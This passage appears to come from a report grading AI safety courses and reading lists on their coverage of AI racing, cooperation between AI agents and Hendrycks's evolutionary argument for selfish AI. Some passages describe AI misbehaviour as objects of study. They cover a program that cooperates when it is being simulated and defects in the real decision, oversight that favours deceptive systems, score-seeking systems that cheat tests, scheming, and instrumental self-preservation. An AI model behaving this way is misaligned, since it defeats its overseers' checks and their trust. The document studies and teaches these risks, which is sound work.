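Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss several remedies. The best known is repeated play, but they point out that a nuclear war is fought only once. For such one-off games they discuss disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and check each other's steps. If two states each have 100 warheads and destroy them one at a time, a state that is cheated has given up only one more warhead than its rival. AI agents could do something similar by adding code that rules out certain moves. However, the steps must be arranged so that neither side gains by stopping partway, which is not always possible.

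### Programs that read each other's code

Unlike people, AI agents can also read each other's programs, which may let them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, without a contract, a mediator or a reputation. General safety courses rarely teach this, though Ngo's further readings included Critch's paper on it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld use the example of two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3 units and places no value on cleaning up the other town. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of units.

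| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 gives to its town** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each fund does better by giving to its own town, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 40. Now suppose each fund's managers choose a program to decide where the money goes, and each program can read the other before deciding.

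The simplest cooperative program gives to climate if the other program is identical, and to its fund's own town otherwise. If both funds submit this program, both get 40. This is a Nash equilibrium because a fund that submitted anything else would get at most 30, as the other fund would then give to its own town.

The usual argument for defecting still holds for any fixed choice by the other fund, but here that choice depends on which program the first fund submits.

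This solution is fragile because the two programs have to match exactly. One extra comment in the code would end the cooperation, and funds with different aims would be unlikely to run identical software.

Oesterheld designed a sturdier program, called εGroundedFairBot. With a probability of 1% it cooperates, which here means giving to climate. Otherwise it runs the other program, gives it both programs as input, and copies what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the 1% chance, which ends the chain of simulations after 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain always gives to climate, and all the others copy it.

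Suppose a fund facing this program uses one that gives to climate with probability p. Giving to climate instead of the town costs the fund 10, so its own money brings it 30 − 10p. The other fund gives to climate with probability 0.01 + 0.99p, which is worth 20 times that number to the first fund. The total is

30 − 10p + 20(0.01 + 0.99p) = 30.2 + 9.8p

This is highest at p = 1, where the fund gets 40. Being generous gives up 10 but brings back 19.8, because the other program almost always copies it. The following table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

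| | Always gives to town | Tests for a copy | εGroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always gives to town** | 30 | 30 | 30.2 |
| **Tests for a copy** | 30 | 40 | 30.2 |
| **εGroundedFairBot** | 29.9 | 29.9 | 40 |

Two programs written to cooperate can still fail to cooperate with each other. The program that tests for a copy of itself gives to its own town when it meets εGroundedFairBot, which isn't a copy, and εGroundedFairBot nearly always gives to its own town too. Two funds that always give to their own towns are also in equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

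There are practical problems too. Each side must be sure that the program it reads is the one that will run. A program that could distinguish a simulation from the real decision could cooperate in the simulation, defect afterwards and collect 50. εGroundedFairBot doesn't need to understand the other program, but it does need a copy it can run, which AI companies would be reluctant to give a rival. Conitzer (2023), in a talk also called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, described the idea as "very theoretical and probably very brittle", but added that Oesterheld had found ways to get this kind of cooperation in actual learning systems.

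Conitzer and Oesterheld also consider agents that cannot read each other's code but know that they are copies or near-copies. Suppose one fund's agent believes that the other will make the same choice with probability s. It can expect 20 + 20s from giving to climate and 30 + 20(1 − s) from giving to its town, so giving to climate is better if s is above 75%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because the agent's choice is good evidence of what its copy will do, while causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't *cause* the copy to do anything. The question is mostly theoretical for people, who don't have exact copies, but companies copy software all the time, so developers may have to decide which theory their agents follow.

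### Evolution as a tool and as a claim

Waterloo's students also read a 2018 paper by Santos and colleagues on social norms, reputations and "the evolution of cooperation". It belongs to evolutionary game theory, a field that is much older than Hendrycks's argument and involves no prediction about AI, so its use in the course does not show that his argument had reached Waterloo.

In a simple model of reputation, for example, agents meet at random and each can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Defectors never help, while discriminators help everyone except agents they know to be defectors. Refusing to help a defector does not hurt a discriminator's reputation. In each meeting, a discriminator knows the other agent's record with probability q. Agents more often copy those with high payoffs.

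If x is the share of discriminators, a discriminator receives 3x on average and gives up x + (1 − x)(1 − q). A defector gives up nothing and receives 3x(1 − q). Discriminators do better than defectors if x is above (1 − q)/(2q).

- With q at 80%, discriminators spread once they make up more than 12.5% of the population.
- With q at 50%, they have to be in the majority already.
- With q at 30%, they lose whatever their share.

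Selection acts in all three cases. Whether it favours the cooperative or the selfish type depends on q, how well agents know each other's records. The model cannot predict q among real AI agents.

A result in evolutionary game theory describes what will spread *if* certain payoffs and a certain rule for copying hold, so a proof or simulation is enough to establish it. The evolutionary framing is the prediction that competition over AI will favour selfish or power-gaining systems. A theorem cannot establish this prediction without evidence about how companies and users really choose between AI systems.

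Someone can therefore accept all of evolutionary game theory and still reject the framing. The framing also doesn't require game theory, as in the arithmetic for the industry with 90 cautious agents and 10 reckless ones, which used none. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches game theory through the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the framing through Hendrycks's work.

The same mathematics can also describe how a single program learns. At MIT, students learn a method called multiplicative weights update, in which an agent gives each of its options a weight and raises the weights of options with high payoffs. Suppose an agent is careful with probability 90% and hasty with probability 10%. In the last round, care would have had a payoff of 1 and haste a payoff of 3. The agent multiplies each weight by one plus a tenth of the option's payoff, so the factors are 1.1 and 1.3, and the probability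 of haste rises to 11.6%. These are the same numbers as in the first round of the industry example.

The word "evolution" in a reading list is therefore weak evidence that the framing has spread, and a course may teach the same equations without using the word. Waterloo gets a (c) and MIT a (d).

### Grades, and the chapter nobody assigned

The table counts sessions by their titles and descriptions, so it may miss racing or selection in a lecture on something else.

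| Course | Sessions | Racing | Interaction between AI systems | Selection | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 13 | none | none | none | (e) |
| Stanford, CS120 | 18 | none | part of one | none | (d) |
| Princeton University | 12 | none | one | part of an optional text | (c) |
| Persily and colleagues | 20 | part of one | one | part of an assigned text | (c) |
| University of Waterloo | 12 | none | about seven | one assigned paper | (c) |
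| MIT OpenCourseWare | 19 | none | nearly all, as mathematics | none | (d) |

None of these courses earns an (a) or a (b). The texts listed for Harvard, Princeton, Waterloo and Stanford's governance course include neither *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* nor the CAIS textbook, which has a chapter on collective action problems. The textbook's format may be one reason for its absence, since most of these courses are seminars built on research papers, and a textbook chapter gives students less to critique. Cost cannot be a reason, because Hendrycks made the book free to download. A teacher who glanced at the publisher's description would also expect a chapter on racing, because it mentions that competition erodes safety standards.

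Other universities may well assign the chapter, most likely in an undergraduate course. Carleton recommends standard textbooks for its game theory. The main one, *Multiagent Systems* by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, dates from 2009.

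## How far the evolutionary framing spread

None of the six university courses compared above assigned *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Most reading lists from research programmes, student groups and individual readers also leave it out.

### Lists from outside the main courses

After taking BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, Collins (2026) published *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. Collins expects competition between companies and between states to spread AI decision-making until people are "completely out of the loop", which is close to Hendrycks's starting point. The list has ten entries on the thesis, including Davidson's sceptical notes, and nine on automation and the loss of human skills, but it does not include Hendrycks's paper. Collins names the Center for AI Safety as an organisation that at least notes the risk, but quotes it on mass unemployment and "human enfeeblement"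 rather than selection. The list gets a narrow (c) on the scale above, for Christiano's essay and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, ran seven weeks of strategy discussions in the winter of 2023–24. In week 6, participants discussed which catastrophes could happen only in a world with several powerful AI developers or systems. Christiano's *What failure looks like* was required reading, and Critch's essay was optional. Participants also had to work out when an arms race is a good model of AI development, and what the payoff tables look like if it is and if it isn't, which few of the other courses ask for.

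MATS also required Nick Bostrom's essay on the "unilateralist's curse", which describes how having many actors can be dangerous even without rivalry or selection. Suppose each of 100 laboratories independently has a 1% chance of judging a dangerous experiment harmless. On average, 99 of them will oppose it, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will misjudge it and go ahead. The winter list gets a narrow (c) for Christiano.

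MATS cut the next round to five weeks because participants had struggled to find time late in the programme (Filan, 2024, *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum v2*). It dropped the question about several powerful actors and made Christiano's essay optional. Evolution comes up in a question about whether humans have "internalized the 'goals' of evolution". This is an analogy for training a single AI system, with no population of AI systems competing. Evolution selected people for having children, yet people use contraception, so a trained system might also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The round gets a narrow (d) for a question on whether countries can coordinate their regulations.

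PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, wanted philosophers, biologists and social scientists for its 2023 reading group. According to *Announcing “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” (facilitated reading group)*, week 5 covered how overseeing AI systems may give an advantage to deceptive ones. This is selection by removal: if 90 of 100 harmful systems are open about it and 10 are deceptive, a monitor that catches 90% of the open ones but only 30% of the deceptive ones leaves nine open and seven deceptive, raising the deceptive share from 10% to 44%. Week 6 covered how a group of systems with no common goal can still push the world in a harmful direction. According to *Announcing new round of Key Phenomena in AI Risk reading*, the group ran again from November 2023 with an extra week for reflection. The outline lists themes but no texts, so its (c) is provisional.

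The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundamentals Program* runs from 20 November to 21 December 2026, at about five hours a week. It is about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), and multi-agent safety is one of its subjects. The description of the earlier *CLR Foundations Course* listed multi-agent safety first among the organisation's priorities, while the new description lists it fourth among recent work. Neither description names any readings, so the programme gets a provisional (d).

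Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, compiled for a 2026 fellowship, comes closest to Hendrycks's subject without including his paper. It recommends "The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations" (25 minutes) and a 40-minute text on "fitness-seeking AIs". The basic idea is to predict an AI's motives by asking which motives lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Suppose one system wants to help its users and another wants only high scores. If neither can cheat on the tests, both behave well and training favours neither. If some tests reward cheating, the score-seeker does better and training favours it. Here the selection comes from the developer's training, whereas in Hendrycks's argument it comes mostly from competition between developers and users. The list gets a (c).

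### The courses side by side

The table leaves out courses for which only a short description or a few weeks of readings are public. It includes the Redwood and Collins lists for comparison.

| Course or list | Date | Time on the subject | Main texts | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, textbook and course | 2024–26 | 84-page chapter | the textbook itself | (a) |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, rewritten course | 2025–26 | all 27 hours | Hammond and colleagues; Hendrycks (15 minutes) | (a) |
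| Cooperative AI Foundation, first course | 2024 | five main sessions | "Evolutionary Pressures" (optional) | (b) |
| AI Safety Atlas | 2026 | one section | the production web; Kulveit and colleagues | (b) |
| MAIA, student course at MIT | 2026 | part of one week in eight | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | (b) |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, technical | 2022–23 | 70 minutes in 2022 | Christiano; Clifton; Dafoe | (c) |
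| PIBBSS reading group | 2023–24 | about two weeks in seven | themes only | (c) |
| MATS, winter | 2023–24 | part of one week in seven | Christiano | (c) |
| Princeton | 2025 | one meeting in 12 | Hammond and colleagues (by choice) | (c) |
| University of Waterloo | 2025 | about seven meetings in 12 | Santos and colleagues | (c) |
| Stanford, AI governance | 2025 | one lecture in 20, plus readings on racing | Hammond and colleagues; *AI 2027* | (c) |
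| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy, earlier version | 2025–26 | 45 minutes, plus an 85-minute option | Toner; Samuel; Kulveit and colleagues (by choice) | (c) |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | about an hour | behavioural selection; fitness-seeking AIs | (c) |
| Collins | 2026 | ten entries | Kulveit and colleagues | (c) |
| BlueDot Impact, AI governance | 2023 | parts of three weeks in eight | Karnofsky; Dafoe; Grace | (d) |
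| Filan, MATS summer | 2024 | one discussion question | none | (d) |
| MIT OpenCourseWare | 2024 | nearly all 19 sessions | mathematics of games and learning | (d) |
| Stanford, CS120 | 2025 | part of one lecture in 18 | not named | (d) |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy, later version | 2026 | at least one lesson | lesson titles only | (d) |
| BlueDot Impact, Frontier AI Governance | 2026 | one unit in six | *Superintelligence Strategy* | (d) |
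| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2026 | one of several subjects | not public | (d) |
| Harvard | 2025 | none of 13 lectures | none | (e) |

Five of the 22 rows include the evolutionary argument, and one of those is Hendrycks's own textbook. The other four come from three organisations, of which only the Cooperative AI Foundation clearly requires it. The exact proportion means little, because several rows are versions of the same course and the rows aren't a random sample.

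### How the argument reached other courses

MAIA's (b) is a borderline case. The core readings for *Threat Models*, the fourth week of the course, include *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which repeats the evolutionary argument in its section on the AI race. MAIA would get an (a) if students read the whole overview. But the overview is at least 40 pages long and MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, so most students probably see only parts of it.

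Two other student courses use the overview. A draft policy fellowship syllabus from the group BASIS assigns 22 minutes of reading from it, made up of the executive summary and selected pages from sections 2 and 5, but omits section 3, on the AI race. *AI, AGI, AI Safety* assigns section 3 specifically, but only for five minutes and "if time permits". The overview has therefore probably made the argument available to more students than the 2023 paper has, though many of them will not have read that part.

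The Cooperative AI Foundation first offered a reading that was very probably the textbook section, and later required the opening of the 2023 paper. The Foundation doesn't explain the change, but the paper works better as a short reading because it discusses selfish AI almost immediately, whereas the textbook section begins with a long general account of evolution.

In turn, the textbook's web page for *Collective Action Problems* now lists the Foundation's 2025 report as further reading. The page's summary is cautious about evolution, stating that "Generalized Darwinism" (the extension of natural selection beyond biology) "may also provide a useful lens" on how people could lose control over AI.

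The Center for AI Safety gives evolution less prominence when it addresses beginners. Hendrycks has also produced a free three-module course on Coursera, an abridged and updated version of the textbook. The Center's one-sentence description of the course lists malicious use, "competitive pressures" and loss of control as the major risks. It does not mention evolution, though the course may still cover it.

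The evolutionary framing also spread through biology. In February 2026, Mahler Revsine gave a talk on Hendrycks's paper to a Johns Hopkins University group that studies deep learning in genomics. Two months later, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their paper on evolvable AI. In its statement, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stresses, as Hendrycks does, that evolution tends to produce "selfish" actors. Most of the courses in the table are older than this debate, so the debate could still influence later editions.

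### Why most courses leave it out

There is little evidence that organisers left Hendrycks's paper out because its argument is disputed. None of them gives controversy as a reason, and none dropped the paper after Boudry and Friederich published their critique in 2025. BlueDot's governance course and both rounds at MATS had already left it out, and the Cooperative AI Foundation made it required reading at about the time the critique appeared. Organisers also like disputed texts because they are good for discussion. Filan made part of Carlsmith's report on scheming AI core reading and offered a rebuttal, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", beside it.

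Teachers might also feel that the argument needs more biology than they have time for. If so, newcomers would probably find the paper hard, and courses would generally avoid evolution. But the host of a reading group in Camps Bay promised in *Reading Group & Discussion* that it would be "a much easier read than usual" for anyone who found technical papers overwhelming. Four people had signed up for 45 minutes of silent reading followed by 45 minutes of discussion. The Cooperative AI Foundation allows only 15 minutes for its extract.

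Courses on machine ethics also cover evolution. The University of Michigan (2026) scheduled consecutive lectures on the prisoner's dilemma, trust and cooperation, and "evolutionary origins", then one on AI safety two weeks later. Students in Stanford's *How to make a moral agent* read 30 pages by the philosopher Brian Skyrms on the stag hunt and the evolution of social structure. Many courses are clearly short of time, as the cuts at MATS show, but that affects every text. Students probably need biology more to judge the evolutionary argument than to understand it.

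A better-supported explanation is that courses already use other texts for the same purpose. If so, courses that use *Gradual Disempowerment* or essays on racing should have little need for Hendrycks's 2023 paper. Collins's list fits this explanation well. So does MAIA's, where *Gradual Disempowerment* is recommended reading and the 2023 paper doesn't appear. In the Atlas section on systemic risks, Grey and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* five times and give Hendrycks's evolutionary argument one sentence. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, so it cannot explain why earlier courses left the argument out. Essays on racing can, since Karnofsky's was available in 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a counterexample because it assigns Hendrycks alongside the report by Hammond and colleagues.

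These texts also cover only part of the same argument. Essays on racing explain why developers neglect safety, and *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how people could lose influence even to obedient AI, but neither explains why AI systems would become selfish. Most courses explain that with instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system will seek them whatever its own goal. In Quillette, Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Instrumental convergence is core reading at MAIA and was the subject of week 3 in the PIBBSS group.

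Instrumental convergence needs only one system that is clever enough to see what would help it, while natural selection needs many systems but no foresight. Boudry finds it strange that most commentators prefer instrumental convergence, because evolution is known to produce selfish creatures, while instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. The preference is easier to understand among course organisers, because a course that covers racing and instrumental convergence already includes both competition and power-seeking AI. Hendrycks would add the claim that competition leads to power-seeking AI, which Boudry and Friederich reject.

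Course designers may also simply choose texts from their own circles. Their own explanations are the best evidence of why they chose what they did, and several say something like this. The person who wrote Redwood Research's list chose ideas "regularly used by me and my coworkers". Ronny Fernandez, who was mainly responsible for the winter list at MATS, tried to be "somewhat impartial" and included texts he disagreed with, but also relied on what people he trusted had found helpful. BlueDot's required summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* was written by Chakravorty and Dewi Erwan, who had helped to design the original Cambridge course.

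Copying syllabuses strengthens the effect. Filan based most of the summer curriculum on the winter one, and BASIS took over a syllabus from a student group at Harvard. A text left off the first list can then be added to the next only by replacing something else. Directories can add to the problem. *Self-study*, an online directory of 24 curricula, includes two courses from the Center for AI Safety but not the Cooperative AI Foundation's, so someone who relied on it would miss the one outside course that clearly requires the evolutionary argument.

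These course designers know Hendrycks's work but choose other parts of it. BlueDot requires his paper on deterrence, Redwood's list includes an article defending the same proposal, and MAIA makes two texts from his organisation core reading. Personal networks and copying help to explain why lists change slowly, but competition from other texts better explains why his evolutionary argument is missing.

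### Did it spread under other names?

There is a good case that the evolutionary framing spread. Fourteen of the 22 rows are graded (c) or higher, so most of these courses and lists contain some idea of selection. The PIBBSS group discussed how oversight can favour deceptive systems, and Redwood recommends a text on AI that seeks whatever gets it selected. Selection also appears in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in Hammond and colleagues' report, which cites Hendrycks. A student who had read all of this would find little in the 2023 paper surprising, and might even understand the subject better, because several of these texts specify who selects and for what.

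However, similar ideas can have separate origins. Christiano's comparison with economies and ecosystems predates Hendrycks's paper by four years, and evolutionary game theory is decades older. A course should count as evidence of spread only if it cites Hendrycks for the argument or teaches his distinctive claim, that competition will make AI systems selfish even if nobody wants them to be. Most of the courses graded (c) do neither. Using the chapter from his textbook is not enough. Clawdemy's *Collective action and multi-agent dynamics*, a lesson in an anonymous online course, builds on that chapter, but its central point is about Nash equilibria that leave everyone worse off.

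People on both sides of the dispute also think the field neglects evolution. Boudry writes that debates about catastrophic AI risk pay it "surprisingly little attention", and Müller and colleagues call the possibility of evolving AI "underappreciated". The Center for AI Safety lists evolutionary theory among the features that distinguish its course from others, which suggests that the argument isn't standard elsewhere. That course has trained more than 1,000 people. BlueDot has trained far more, and the public materials for its courses compared here don't include the evolutionary argument.
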